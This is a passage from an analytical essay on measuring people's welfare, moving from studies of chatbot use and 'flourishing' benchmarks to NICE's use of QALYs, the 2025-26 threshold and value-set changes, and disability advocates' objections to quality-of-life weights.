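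The four outcomes did not all move in the same direction. In March 2025, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reported that personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but, at moderate levels of use, with less dependence and less problematic use. Voice was associated with better outcomes when used briefly and worse ones after long daily use. But in a later revision of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report no significant effects of any of the assigned conditions. Heavier use was still linked to worse outcomes, but the trial can't show whether it caused them, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot.

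The largest of these studies on companion apps is a survey rather than a trial. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. The well-being score averaged six questions on life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. More intense use was associated with higher well-being (a regression coefficient of 0.27), but using the bots mainly for companionship was associated with lower well-being (−0.48).

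The two results are consistent when companionship users are considered separately. In the model that does this, each extra unit of intensity went with 0.30 more well-being among other users, but with almost no difference (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01) among people who came mainly for companionship. Intensity also partly measures enthusiasm for the product, since five of its seven questions concern emotional connection and how far the bots are part of daily life. When Zhang and colleagues studied the 237 people who donated their chat logs, and classified companionship from what those users had written, intensity was no longer linked to higher well-being, though companionship was still linked to lower well-being.

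The number of companionship users depended on how they were counted. Only 12% chose companionship as their main purpose, but 51% described their favourite bot as a friend, partner or something similar, and 93% of those who shared their logs had at least one companionship conversation. Since everyone answered the survey only once, it can't show whether companions make people unhappy or unhappy people seek out companions. The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) therefore goes further than the data support.

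The studies give little reason to think that a general-purpose assistant makes the average user's life noticeably better or worse within a month. But a few weeks may be too short to show an effect, most participants were not in trouble, and the averages can hide effects on the minority who are. A purpose-built tool may also do better. In the student trial of an AI well-being tool, loneliness fell faster among those who had it.

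### Who picks the horizon and the instrument?

Based on the results of Kirk and colleagues, a company could choose the warm assistant because of users' mood after each chat. It could also call the two assistants tied on health scores, then choose the warm one because users like it. To reject the warm assistant, the company would have to give weight to users' sadness at parting or consider results after the first week. All of these measures are respectable, and the company could justify either choice without changing a survey question.

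*Position* does little to prevent this. It recommends the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler for studies, alongside outcomes specific to the user's decision, and suggests follow-ups "days or weeks later". A provider could meet all of that with a mood question on day three, though the disclosures *Position* asks of providers would at least let a critic see that the provider had done so.

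*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) recommends that experts in each field and people with experience of the situation help decide which data and proxies to use. It leaves open whether assistants should try to raise well-being or only avoid harming it. Choosing between these goals is also part of choosing a measure, because a company with the null results above could meet a goal of doing no harm but would not meet a goal of improving lives.

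The practical details of a survey can matter as much as its questions. OpenAI used a pop-up on the ChatGPT website to ask voice mode users whether they saw ChatGPT more as a tool or as a companion. People who used ChatGPT only on their phones never saw the survey, even though voice mode had first been available only on phones. The researchers disclosed that the survey ran on the website, a choice probably made for convenience.

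The best protection is probably for a company to publish the questionnaire, the dates and its decision rule before the test begins, and to report every outcome afterwards. Medical researchers register their trials for the same reason. It would also help to measure at several points, say after one week, three months and a year, and to agree in advance to go by the latest result if they conflict. Waiting a year would slow a company down, since it releases models more often than that, but it could still release them on short-term evidence and commit to withdrawing any that did badly later.

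### Benchmarks that score "flourishing"

Some developers would rather not wait for people's lives to change, so they test the assistant on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. A second language model receives each question, the assistant's answer and a rubric with criteria such as whether the answer supports close relationships, and returns a score. A company can score thousands of answers this way in an afternoon.

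Gloo, an American technology company that serves churches and other faith groups, introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark in 2025. It has 1,229 questions on seven dimensions. Six come from Harvard research on flourishing: character, close relationships, happiness, meaning, health and financial stability. The seventh is faith and spirituality. The best of the first 28 models tested scored 72 out of 100, and the models' scores on faith were among their lowest.

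The benchmark combines the dimensions with a geometric mean, which multiplies the seven scores and takes the seventh root. One low score therefore reduces the result more than it would reduce an ordinary average. A model with 80 on six dimensions and 10 on faith has an ordinary average of 70 but a geometric mean of about 59. Without the faith dimension, it would score 80. Many religious people would say that a life without faith is missing something essential, while many others would say that an assistant should stay out of matters of faith. Gloo openly chose to include faith, but users of the 28 models did not vote on that choice.

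A judge model also needs to be checked against an external standard. To screen GPT-4o's advice, Luettgau and colleagues had licensed clinicians, career coaches and family counsellors write rubrics and grade examples, then trained a small model to imitate them. The model matched the professionals' five-level rating of harm 70% of the time, and 96% of the time when it only had to tell safe advice from harmful advice.

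The judge's agreement with experts about advice doesn't show that the advice helps anyone. In the same trial, reviewers found that only 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful, and most people followed its advice, yet their well-being was no better than that of people who had talked about hobbies. An assistant could do very well on a flourishing benchmark without affecting whether its users flourish. To test whether the scores predict flourishing, somebody would have to compare them with what happens to users afterwards.

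### Self-reports on the five tests

A company that surveys people about their lives has many choices to make, including which instrument to use, when to use it and whom to ask, but these are easy to reduce. Once the company has committed to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, it can't quietly reword an item or reweight the total. A flourishing benchmark gives its owner much more choice, because the owner writes the questions, the rubric and the rule for combining scores, and picks the judge.

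Self-reports do well on the second test, as long as the company also asks people who have left. Ruth's life satisfaction can rise because she closed the app and rang a friend, and mood ratings taken only at the end of a chat would miss that improvement.

Self-reports are weakest on the third test. The assistant could raise Ruth's score by lowering her expectations of the man, and neither a validated questionnaire nor a control group would reveal it. Answers to some questions are harder to shift this way. Her expectations of friends affect how satisfied she is with her friendships, but they have little effect on how many friends she saw last week.

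Ruth can see her own answers, and the company can let her revise them, which is more than she could do with an idealized preference. But she has no say in which questions the company asks or how much weight it gives her friendships relative to her mood. A benchmark contains no information about her, so she has nothing to correct.

The main strength of asking people is that outsiders can check a company's results. Zhang and colleagues recruited Character.AI users through a survey site and needed no data from the company. Anyone can ask an assistant's current and former users the same standard questions and compare the answers with the company's published results. An outsider can also rerun a benchmark if its owner releases the questions and the judge, but will only learn whether the owner calculated the scores correctly.

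## What happened when health systems put a number on quality of life?

Health systems have far more experience than AI companies of using a welfare score to make decisions. In England, a public body called the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends which new treatments the National Health Service (NHS) should fund. Since it was founded in 1999, NICE has judged treatments partly by their cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY). One QALY is a year in full health, or a longer period in worse health. The NHS normally has three months to make funding available for a drug that NICE recommends, so the score affects which treatments people can get.

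QALYs measure health, which is only part of welfare. They are still probably the longest trial of a single welfare-like score in public decisions.

### From a questionnaire to a price

The calculation usually starts with EQ-5D, a questionnaire that asks patients about their mobility, self-care, usual activities such as work or housework, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression that day. The newer version, EQ-5D-5L, offers five answers to each question, from no problems to extreme problems. ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026) explains that the answers form a five-digit profile, in which 11111 is full health and 55555 is the worst possible state. There are 3,125 possible profiles (5⁵). Someone with slight trouble walking, none washing or dressing, slight trouble with housework, moderate pain and slight anxiety has the profile 21232.

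To estimate how bad it is to live in the state a profile describes, researchers ask members of the public to imagine it in an exercise called the time trade-off. An interviewer offers a choice between ten years in the state and a shorter life in full health, then varies the shorter life until the person finds the two equally good. If that happens at seven years, the state has a weight of 7/10, or 0.7. For a state that seems worse than being dead, the interviewer adds ten years of full health before the ten bad years. Someone who finds those twenty years as good as six years in full health gives the state a weight of (6 − 10)/10, or −0.4.

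No one could complete 3,125 of these exercises. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) reports 1,200 interviews with a representative sample of British adults, covering 102 states. Participants could mark answers they would reconsider, and the researchers excluded those answers. They then used a statistical model to estimate weights for the remaining states. The result is a value set, a table of the amounts to subtract from 1 for each problem in a profile. If the deductions for 21232 were 0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10 (invented figures), its weight would be 0.7.

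Multiplying the weight by time gives QALYs. Suppose a drug adds two years of life at a weight of 0.7, which makes 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 QALYs. If it costs £45,000 more than current care, each QALY costs £45,000/1.4, or about £32,000. For two decades NICE's standard limit was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, so the drug would normally have been too expensive. Since April 2026 the range has been £25,000 to £35,000, which includes the drug's cost per QALY.

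NICE's committees have some discretion. If a condition is severe enough, they multiply the QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7. With the smaller multiplier, the drug counts as producing 1.68 QALYs at about £27,000 each and would have passed under the old limit too. Committees also hear from patients, carers and doctors before they decide.

The arithmetic assumes that people trade time at a constant rate. A person who would give up three years out of ten should also give up six out of twenty, or the weight would depend on how long the health state lasts. Apart from the severity multiplier, the arithmetic treats a QALY as equally valuable whoever receives it.

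### A threshold in a trade deal

According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025), NICE adopted the old limit in 2004 to reflect its committees' past decisions, as a compromise between affordability and access. The limit did not come from research into what a year of health is worth. Only NICE's board could change it, and only for reasons connected with health and social care.

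On 1 December 2025 the British government announced that it would raise both ends of the range by £5,000, alongside a trade deal with the United States. The UK government's *Landmark UK-US pharmaceuticals deal to safeguard medicines access and drive vital investment* promised patients faster access to new drugs and promised drug exporters at least three years without American tariffs. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Government Announces Agreement in Principle with the United Kingdom* (2025) presented the deal as correcting long-standing imbalances in pharmaceutical trade. NICE (2025) wrote that day that the higher threshold was meant to "improve the operating environment for pharmaceutical companies in the UK". It expected to recommend three to five medicines or new uses a year on top of the about 70 it already recommended.

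Ministers could not yet set the threshold, so the government consulted on changing the rules. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) reports 203 responses. Many respondents warned of political interference, and 76% opposed a plan to let NICE skip consultation when ministers change the threshold. Some, including drug companies, wanted ministers to control more of NICE's methods. The government went ahead with its plan but refused to give ministers control of these other methods. It argued that the threshold is a matter of public policy because it determines how much of the health budget goes to new treatments, but that NICE should set its other methods independently, based on evidence.

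That division is sensible in principle, because voters can remove a government that spends too much or too little on medicines, but they can't remove NICE's board. Samantha Roberts, then NICE's chief executive, also said it was right for the government to decide how much to spend on health. But the main reasons for this increase were trade and investment, which aren't evidence about patients' health.

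Some health economists expect patients overall to be worse off. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE medicines thresholds* cites University of York estimates that existing NHS care produces a QALY for £5,000 to £15,000. At those rates, the £35,000 that buys one QALY from a new drug could buy 2.3 to 7 QALYs elsewhere in the NHS. The health secretary, Wes Streeting, said the government would not cut services to pay for the drugs. Ed Wilson, a health economist at the University of Exeter, replied in effect that even new money could do more good if spent on waiting lists or medication reviews. Other economists thought it was too early to tell.

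The early figures come from the drug industry. *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* (Marshall, 2026) reports an estimate that the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) published in November. Counting the people who gain can't settle the economists' argument, which is about other patients who might have gained more from the same money.

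Raising the threshold did not change how QALYs are calculated, so the drug in the example still produces 1.4 QALYs. In its announcement, the government also backed a new value set, which changed the number of QALYs that a treatment produces.

### A new table with different winners

NICE had been using a value set based on interviews from the early 1990s and designed for an older version of EQ-5D, which had three answers per question. Researchers published a replacement for England in 2018, but NICE refused to use it after independent reviewers raised concerns about the quality of the data and the modelling.

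The next attempt had stricter checks. According to NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), an independent team reviewed the study's plan, inspected the data at fixed points and tested whether it could reproduce the results. Rowen and colleagues chose their statistical model by criteria they had set in advance, and the study was peer reviewed. EuroQol, the non-profit foundation that develops and licenses the questionnaire, funded the study and sat on its steering group with NICE, the NHS and the health department. EuroQol has an interest in health systems continuing to use EQ-5D, but no obvious interest in helping any particular kind of drug.

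*Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the British health economics institute OHE, reports that mobility and self-care count for relatively less in the new table, while anxiety or depression and usual activities count for more. Of the five questions, pain still matters most. British people may have come to care more about mental health, but the questionnaire and the interview method also changed, so we can't tell from the tables alone how much of the difference comes from people's values.

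The new weights are also mostly higher than the old ones and closer together, and this difference had larger effects. Under the old table, an extreme problem on any question triggered a fixed deduction of 0.269, in addition to the deduction for the problem itself. Relieving someone's only extreme problem therefore added 0.269 to their weight, on top of the gain from the relief itself. The new table has no such fixed deduction, and it raises the weights of bad states more than those of mild ones.

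An invented example shows why this helps some drugs and hurts others. One drug adds two years of life in the better of two health states. Another doesn't extend life but moves patients from the worse state to the better one for five years.

| | Old table | New table |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the worse state | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Weight of the better state | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| QALYs from two extra years in the better state | 1.40 | 1.56 |
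| QALYs from five years in the better state, not the worse | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The drugs and patients are the same, but the first drug gains because each added year now counts for more. The second loses because the gap between the two states has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.13.

Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, found the same pattern in real decisions. They obtained the economic models behind 39 decisions that NICE published between 2016 and 2024, translated the old weights into new ones and reran the models, changing nothing else.

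| Type of treatment | Decisions | Average change in QALYs gained | Average change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer drugs | 17 | +12.5% | −11.1% |
| Non-cancer, improves only quality of life | 11 | −37.5% | +61.4% |
| Non-cancer, also extends life | 11 | Up in 7, down in 4 | Down in 7, up in 4 |

Every cancer drug did better, and every treatment in the second row did worse, including those for migraine, ulcerative colitis, sleep apnoea, eczema and psoriasis. A cancer drug that cost £38,000 per QALY under the old table would typically fall to about £33,000, which is under the new £35,000 limit. A skin treatment that cost £23,000 per QALY would typically rise to about £37,000. It would have passed under the old rules but could fail under the new ones, even with the higher threshold.

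The sample was small, and Biz and colleagues didn't design it to represent all of NICE's work. But they are confident about the direction of the effects, because it follows from the shape of the two tables. NICE adds that most treatments in the second group had produced very few QALYs to begin with, so a modest price cut could bring them back within the limit. It expects no significant loss of access but acknowledges that people with some chronic and disabling conditions could be worse off.

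NICE has since adopted the table, and confirmed the decision on 27 August 2026, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026). Lamb writes for the ABPI, which had re-run 71 appraisals itself and warned that patients could lose access to some medicines. In its consultation, NICE had proposed to use the new table only for evaluations that started after the change, and not to reopen old decisions just because of it.

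### Did anyone choose the table for its results?

The timing looks bad because officials had an estimate of the commercial effect before NICE consulted anyone about adopting the new value set. On 1 December 2025, months before the value set was published, the government attributed a 25% rise in medicine pricing to the threshold and the value set together. Merron, a health minister, said in the parliamentary answer *Drugs* (2026) that NICE and NHS England had jointly estimated the cost of the two changes as part of the trade agreement. Merron said most of the price rise would come from the threshold but could not give the exact split.

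Nothing in this record suggests that anyone altered the weights to suit drug companies. The researchers had published their plan in 2023, well before the deal. The 2018 table had shown similar winners and losers in earlier tests, and NICE turned it down. The industry also had reason to dislike parts of the new table, since some of its products now score much worse. A better criticism is that a decision meant to rest on evidence became part of a bargain before NICE had consulted on it. NICE's *The EQ-5D-5L* explains that the two changes followed separate routes after the joint announcement. That offers some protection, but the government had already promised to support the value set.

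The wording of the interviews may matter more than the timing. In a time trade-off, people imagine their own health and decide how much life they would give up to improve it, not whom the NHS should treat first. OHE points out that when researchers ask whom to prioritise at the end of life, many people would put better quality of life ahead of more time. The new value set shifts weight toward more time. Both answers can be sincere because the questions are different, but NICE uses people's choices about their own health to help decide whom to treat. A committee could follow every rule of good survey practice and still ask the wrong question.

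### Why use an explicit number at all?

The best argument for the QALY is that a health service with a limited budget has to compare benefits to different patients. If it pays £45,000 for two more years of one patient's life, it can't spend that money on treating someone else's migraines. A committee that refuses to put a number on either benefit still chooses between them. It may choose because of a moving story, a well-organized patient group or a persuasive specialist, and nobody outside the committee can tell how much each one mattered.

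An explicit number opens that choice to criticism. Biz and colleagues could re-run old decisions because NICE gave them the models and the weights were written down. Because the threshold is explicit, the York economists can argue that it is too high. NICE consulted on the new value set in spring 2026 and published studies of who would lose from it before making its decision. A single measure also makes it harder for lobbying to determine which of two equally good drugs is approved.

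Critics reply that publishing a judgment doesn't make it fair. Disability advocates argue that QALYs discriminate against disabled people, an objection that has led to bans on some uses of QALYs in the United States. A figure as precise as £32,143 per QALY also looks like a finding, which can discourage people from asking where it came from. It depends on how 1,200 people imagined living in health states that many of them had never experienced. An explicit threshold is also easier to bargain over than a committee's general sense of what is worthwhile, and American trade negotiators asked for a £5,000 increase.

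The last objection has some force, but having no threshold would be worse. Negotiators could still press the government to approve more drugs, and outsiders would find it harder to see what it had given up. In this case a member of Parliament could ask how much of the 25% came from each change, and the government had to reply, even though its answer was incomplete. The number needs to be protected from the people who control it, and the QALY's history suggests what kind of protection would help.

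### What carries over to AI assistants

A company that measures users' welfare also needs a scoring table and a threshold, though it may not call them that. It uses the table to weigh relief from worry against a false belief, and the threshold to decide how much revenue to give up for a given improvement, or how low a score has to be before it withholds a release.

Suppose independent researchers find that one version of an assistant raises life satisfaction by 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Over a year, that is 0.1 WELLBYs per user. If that version also brings in £24 less per user over the year, the company gives up £240 in revenue for each WELLBY. A company willing to give up as much as £500 per WELLBY would release it, but one willing to give up only £100 would not. Both could truthfully say that outsiders measure their users' welfare. A company can therefore let outsiders control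 the measure and still control the decision by setting the threshold itself, as long as nobody asks about the threshold.

A company could easily copy NICE's check on the new value set. Before changing its welfare score, it could apply the new version to its last forty product decisions and publish which ones would have been reversed. If every reversal favoured the product that earned more, users would have reason to question the change. The check would reveal cases like the earlier example of assistants A and B, in which a small change in weights changed the winner.

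The comparison has limits. NICE needs one table for everyone because its patients share a budget, so a pound spent on one isn't available to another. An assistant can give Ruth a frank answer without taking anything from the next user. She could weight honesty heavily and comfort lightly, somebody else could do the opposite, and the assistant could serve both. There is therefore much less reason to use the public's average weights. A company that releases one model to everybody still has to compare people, because it must decide whether small benefits to many users outweigh serious harm to a few. But it could often avoid that by offering more than one version, which a health service with a fixed budget can't do.

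EQ-5D would also miss most of what matters in Ruth's case. She would probably report no problems with walking, washing, work or pain, and perhaps slight anxiety. An evening of reassurance might move her from 11112 to 11111, the score for full health, whether or not the man loves her.

Another difference is who is in charge. Drug companies submit evidence to NICE, but they don't write the value set or set the threshold, and NICE earns nothing when their sales go up. An AI company that scores its own assistant has all of these roles. The British government does have an economic interest in the drug industry, and in July 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care published growth goals agreed with NICE, in *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) economic growth goals* (2026). But the government also answers to voters, some of whom are patients, while the people who decide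 what ChatGPT or Claude should count as a benefit are not elected.

### The QALY on the five tests

NICE has few free choices about the value set once a study has begun, because the researchers fix the sample, the method and the rule for picking a model beforehand. NICE still decides which questionnaire to use and whether to adopt the result, and by the time it decides on adoption it knows which treatments will gain. The threshold is much less constrained. Ministers can now change it without NICE having to consult anyone, although general public law still requires their decision to be fair and reasonable.

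QALYs can rise while a company's revenue falls. A cheap treatment that cures people in a week can score better than an expensive one they take for life, and NICE would prefer the cheap one. This separation from revenue is probably the QALY's clearest advantage over return visits or chat ratings.

The measure also offers decent protection against a product that changes what its users want. The weights come from the general public, so a drug can't raise them by making its own patients care less about pain. It could still change how patients fill in the questionnaire, for instance if they get used to their symptoms and start calling them slight. An assistant, unlike a drug, talks to people about their standards, so a company that used EQ-5D for its users would have less of this protection than NICE has.

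The weakest point is how little a patient can correct the measure. She reports her own health, but she can't change the weights in her own case, even if she thinks the table gives too little weight to being able to dress herself. She can respond to a consultation or speak to a committee, and patients and members of the public helped shape the new study. NICE also accepts other measures when there is evidence that EQ-5D doesn't suit a condition. Using the same weights for everyone may be unavoidable when patients share a budget, but an AI company would need a different justification.

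Outsiders can check a good deal, because the value set is public, researchers can request the interview data from EuroQol, and free software converts old answers into new weights. They can't check the discounts that drug companies give the NHS, which are confidential. Biz and colleagues repeated their analysis with the real prices and found the same general trends, but they couldn't publish those results. NICE also used confidential data to predict that few patients would lose access to treatments that now score worse, so the people most affected have to take that prediction on trust.

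## Why do disability advocates object to such numbers, and are they right?

A patient can't change the weights behind a QALY, and many disability advocates think those weights are unfair. Suppose a wheelchair user's health has a weight of 0.6. A drug that gives her ten more years produces 6 QALYs, while the same ten years for someone in full health would produce 10. Advocates object both to this discount and to how researchers arrive at the 0.6, usually by asking people who have never needed a wheelchair.

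### Ten years that count as six

The British philosopher John Harris called the discount "double jeopardy" in *QALYfying the value of life* (1987). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A disability lowers the weight of every year a person lives with it.
2. Some treatments save a disabled person's life without removing her disability.
3. Such a treatment produces fewer QALYs for her than the same number of added years would for someone without a disability.
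4. A health service that wants the most QALYs for its money will therefore put her behind the other patient.
5. If both of them want to go on living, they have an equal claim to be saved.
6. So the service treats her unjustly.

Harris objected that after a person has suffered a loss through bad luck, "along come QALYs and finish her off", because that loss then counts against her when she needs help.

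The first four steps are mostly arithmetic, so the dispute is about the fifth. The QALY is attractive because most people would choose a short healthy life over a longer one in severe discomfort. Harris pointed out that that choice is between two futures for the same person. I might prefer one good year to three bad ones, but it doesn't follow that doctors should save you and let me die if you would get the good year and I would get the three bad ones.

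*Double jeopardy and the use of QALYs in health care allocation*, a 1995 paper by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer and three colleagues, defends the QALY using John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules without knowing who they will turn out to be. Suppose two patients need the only available treatment. Each would gain ten years, one at a weight of 1 and the other at 0.6, and you have an even chance of being either. If doctors save the patient with the higher weight, you can expect 0.5 × 10 = 5 QALYs. If they toss a coin, you can expect 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 4. Your chance of surviving is one half under both rules, so a self-interested person would pick the first rule.

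Harris replied in *Double jeopardy and the veil of ignorance* (1995). The QALY's defenders responded with *Double jeopardy, the equal value of lives and the veil of ignorance*, which lists his two main criticisms: he rejected both the idea that lives can have unequal value and the use of the veil. The second seems to me to weaken the argument more, because the calculation treats two patients as two possible futures of one chooser, a step Harris had objected to in 1987. Someone born with a disability never has the future without it, and the QALY rule always gives her lower priority.

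Harris's own rule is also open to objection. He wanted health services to save as many lives as possible rather than as many years, except when the extra time is so short that it may not be worth having. In his example, six people could each gain one year, and a seventh, George, could gain seven years from an operation that costs five times as much as one of theirs. Maximizing QALYs would mean treating George, but Harris would save the six. Many people would agree with him, but fewer would if the choice were between one year each for two people and forty years for one. Still, a critic of the disability discount can accept that length of life matters and deny that a disabled person's years should count for less.

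### How often does the discount matter?

Defenders of the QALY point out that health services decide which treatments to approve, not which patients may have them. If a heart drug passes NICE's test, a wheelchair user gets it on the same terms as anyone else. Steven Pearson, then president of the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), an American non-profit that assesses drugs, argued in an interview for the National Council on Disability's *Quality-Adjusted Life Years and the Devaluation of Life with Disability* (2019) that people who start with a low weight are not at a disadvantage, because raising someone's weight from 0.3 to 0.5 counts for as much as raising it from 0.8 to 1.

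Pearson is right about treatments that improve health, but his point doesn't cover treatments that prolong life and leave the disability in place. If the disease is disabling, as muscular dystrophy is, everyone who needs the drug has a low quality-of-life weight, so approving treatments rather than patients doesn't help them.

The evidence on actual assessments is mixed. *Do QALY-based CEAs discriminate against disabled patients?* (Ma, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) compared disabled and non-disabled patients in 11 published analyses of treatments for chronic diseases such as diabetes and arthritis. In nine of them the disabled group did better, such as by gaining more QALYs or having a lower cost per QALY. People in poor health often have more to gain from treatment. This is good evidence against the claim that QALYs always disadvantage disabled people, but the QALY formula still discounts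 the years that treatment adds to a disabled person's life.

*The Paradox of Life Extension with Traditional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* models treatments for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which gradually takes away the ability to walk and shortens life. In the model, a hypothetical drug that slowed the disease and postponed death was worth less than one that only slowed the disease. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a payer values a QALY at $100,000, and that an added year of life counts as 0.3 QALYs but requires $60,000 of care. That year adds $30,000 of benefit and $60,000 of cost, so keeping the patient alive reduces the drug's value by $30,000.

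*The QALY is ableist* argues that the result is even stranger for states that the public rates as worse than being dead. At a weight of −0.4, ten more years of life count as −4 QALYs, so a free drug that saved the patient's life would count as harming her, even if she were glad to be alive.

### Whose ratings count?

The complaint about where the weights come from is a separate argument. A person could accept that a worse year should count for less and still think that researchers have misjudged which years are worse. It goes like this:

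1. A weight should reflect how good or bad life in a given state is.
2. People who live in that state know more about it than people who imagine it.
3. Most weights come from the general public, few of whom have lived in the states they rate.
4. The public rates many disabilities as worse than disabled people do.
5. So many of the weights are too low.

The National Council on Disability cites a review in which 76% of studies used the public's preferences. It also cites a British study of more than 1,000 people, 24% of whom said that needing a wheelchair for life would be worse than death. In an American survey, 47% named blindness as the worst condition that could happen to them, ahead of AIDS and heart disease. Some researchers answer that a sample of the public includes disabled people. ISPOR's *Disability and Health State Utility Values* replies that a minority's views won't be well represented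 when most participants belong to the majority.

The questionnaire can add to the problem. In the older version of EQ-5D, the mobility question was about walking, and the worst answer was "I am confined to bed". No answer fitted someone who went everywhere in a wheelchair.

One reason to ask the public anyway is that taxpayers fund the service. Another is that most of them don't yet know which illnesses they will have, much like people buying insurance. Pearson would keep the public's ratings but first tell people what patients say, since healthy people may also underestimate how bad a condition is, such as painful psoriasis. David Wasserman, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, told the Council that people would almost surely disregard the information.

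Using disabled people's own ratings causes a different problem, which Wasserman and two colleagues named the "QALY trap" in *How to Allocate Scarce Health Resources Without Discriminating Against People with Disabilities* (2016). Suppose the public gives life in a wheelchair a weight of 0.5 and wheelchair users give it 0.9.

| Treatment | QALYs with the public's weight | QALYs with wheelchair users' weight |
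|---|---|---|
| Ten more years, still in a wheelchair | 5 | 9 |
| No extra years, but ten years of walking again | 5 | 1 |

The users' higher rating makes it easier to justify treatment that keeps them alive but harder to justify a cure for those who want one, and no weight gives both treatments a high score.

People with cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that blocks the lungs with mucus, had this problem. When NICE assessed the drug Orkambi in 2016, the typical patient in the manufacturer's study had already rated their health at 1, the same as full health. NICE heard that these patients had never known life without the disease. Because their ratings left no room for improvement, the calculation could count only the drug's effect on length of life, and the estimated cost was £218,000 to £349,000 per QALY. ICER used lower weights based on lung function, so its calculation could also count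 the benefit of slowing the disease, but its estimate was even higher, at about $891,000 per QALY.

The Council presents the case as an example of the danger that QALYs pose to disabled people. I think it shows a fault in the measure, but I don't think the disability discount kept the drug out, because NICE's estimate was far above the limit even though patients had rated themselves in full health. The price was the larger obstacle. NHS England agreed a deal with the manufacturer in October 2019, shortly before the Council's report came out.

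### Is a contented disabled person mistaken?

In 1999 Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger published interviews with 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54% said their quality of life was good or excellent, though most outsiders would have expected otherwise. Albrecht and Devlieger called this the disability paradox. Those who were satisfied often spoke of a balance between body, mind and spirit and of good relationships with others.

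Later work found similar answers even among people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. In a 2011 survey by Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues, 47 of 65 such people described themselves as happy and 18 as unhappy. Only about half of those contacted responded, so the true share of happy people could be lower.

Studies that follow the same people for years give less encouraging results. Richard Lucas reported in 2007 that life satisfaction in German and British surveys fell substantially when people became disabled and, on average, recovered little. A year later Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee estimated from British data that people regained about 30% to 50% of the loss, depending on how severe the disability was. These results are compatible with the paradox, since people can become much less satisfied and still rate their lives as good. But they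 count against the Council's statement that disabled people consistently report about as much satisfaction as others, at least for people who become disabled as adults.

*An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* followed disabled Australians and suggests there may be no paradox. The group with consistently high scores contained fewer people with each type of disability, so perhaps some people fare better. However, the study used the SF-6D, a health score that includes limits on physical functioning and weights the answers by people's preferences between health states. A contented person who can't climb stairs loses points on it, so the result doesn't show whether she is wrong to be content.

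The American philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues in *The Minority Body* (2016) that physical disability is in itself a way of being different, not a way of being worse off. It can still be bad for a particular person, and an inaccessible or hostile society can make it much worse. When disabled people say their lives are good, many people dismiss this as an adaptive preference, a sign that they have adjusted to a bad situation. Barnes replies that this is circular. Dismissing a blind woman's testimony in this way assumes that blindness is bad for her, which is the question her testimony was evidence on. Being gay in a prejudiced society also has real costs, but most of us wouldn't dismiss a gay man's happiness with being gay as mere adaptation.

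Barnes's argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to discount disabled people's testimony. It doesn't prove that their ratings are always right, and a critic can sometimes meet the burden with independent evidence. Dylan Smith and colleagues found in 2006 that people who had once had a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen that drains waste into a bag, rated life with one lower than current patients did. The former patients had lived both with and without a colostomy, but they were relying on memory and might have forgotten how well they had managed.

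"Adaptation" also covers several things. A newly blind man may learn to use a cane, move to a flat near a station and take up music. If so, his life has improved and his higher rating is accurate. He may also have changed how he uses the rating scale, or he may have given up hoping for things that a better transport system would have allowed. We can't tell from his rating alone which of these happened. I would still start by believing him, because the alternative is to believe people who know less about his life. I would then look for specific reasons to doubt any of his answers.

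### Counting every added year the same

It is harder than it looks to remove the discount and keep a single score. Consider three claims about treatments that each give someone ten more years:

- Saving a disabled person who stays disabled is worth as much as saving a non-disabled person.
- Saving a disabled person and also curing her is worth more than saving her without a cure.
- Saving a disabled person and curing her is worth as much as saving a non-disabled person, since both then live ten years without a disability.

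Each claim seems reasonable, but they can't all be true. The first and third imply that the cure adds nothing, which contradicts the second. Using the QALY means giving up the first. Barnes could reject the second for people who don't regard their disability as a loss. *Bubbles under the wallpaper*, a paper on rationing from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asks whether the objection might rest on a mistake. I don't think the contradiction shows that, but it does mean that whoever builds the score has to choose which of the three claims to give up.

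ICER responded to its critics in December 2018 with a second measure, the equal value of life years gained (evLYG), which it reports alongside the QALY. The evLYG gives every year of life that a treatment adds the same weight, whatever the patient's health. Health improvements during years the patient would have lived anyway count as they do in the QALY.

The National Council on Disability illustrates the difference with an example. Connie and Bill both use wheelchairs, have a weight of 0.5 and will die in four years without treatment. With treatment, each will live 20 years, but Connie's drug doesn't change her disability, while Bill's restores him to full health. For simplicity, each added year counts as 1 in the evLYG column.

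| | QALYs gained | evLYG |
|---|---|---|
| Connie | (20 × 0.5) − (4 × 0.5) = 8 | 16 added years = 16 |
| Bill | (20 × 1) − (4 × 0.5) = 18 | 16 added years + (4 × 0.5) = 18 |

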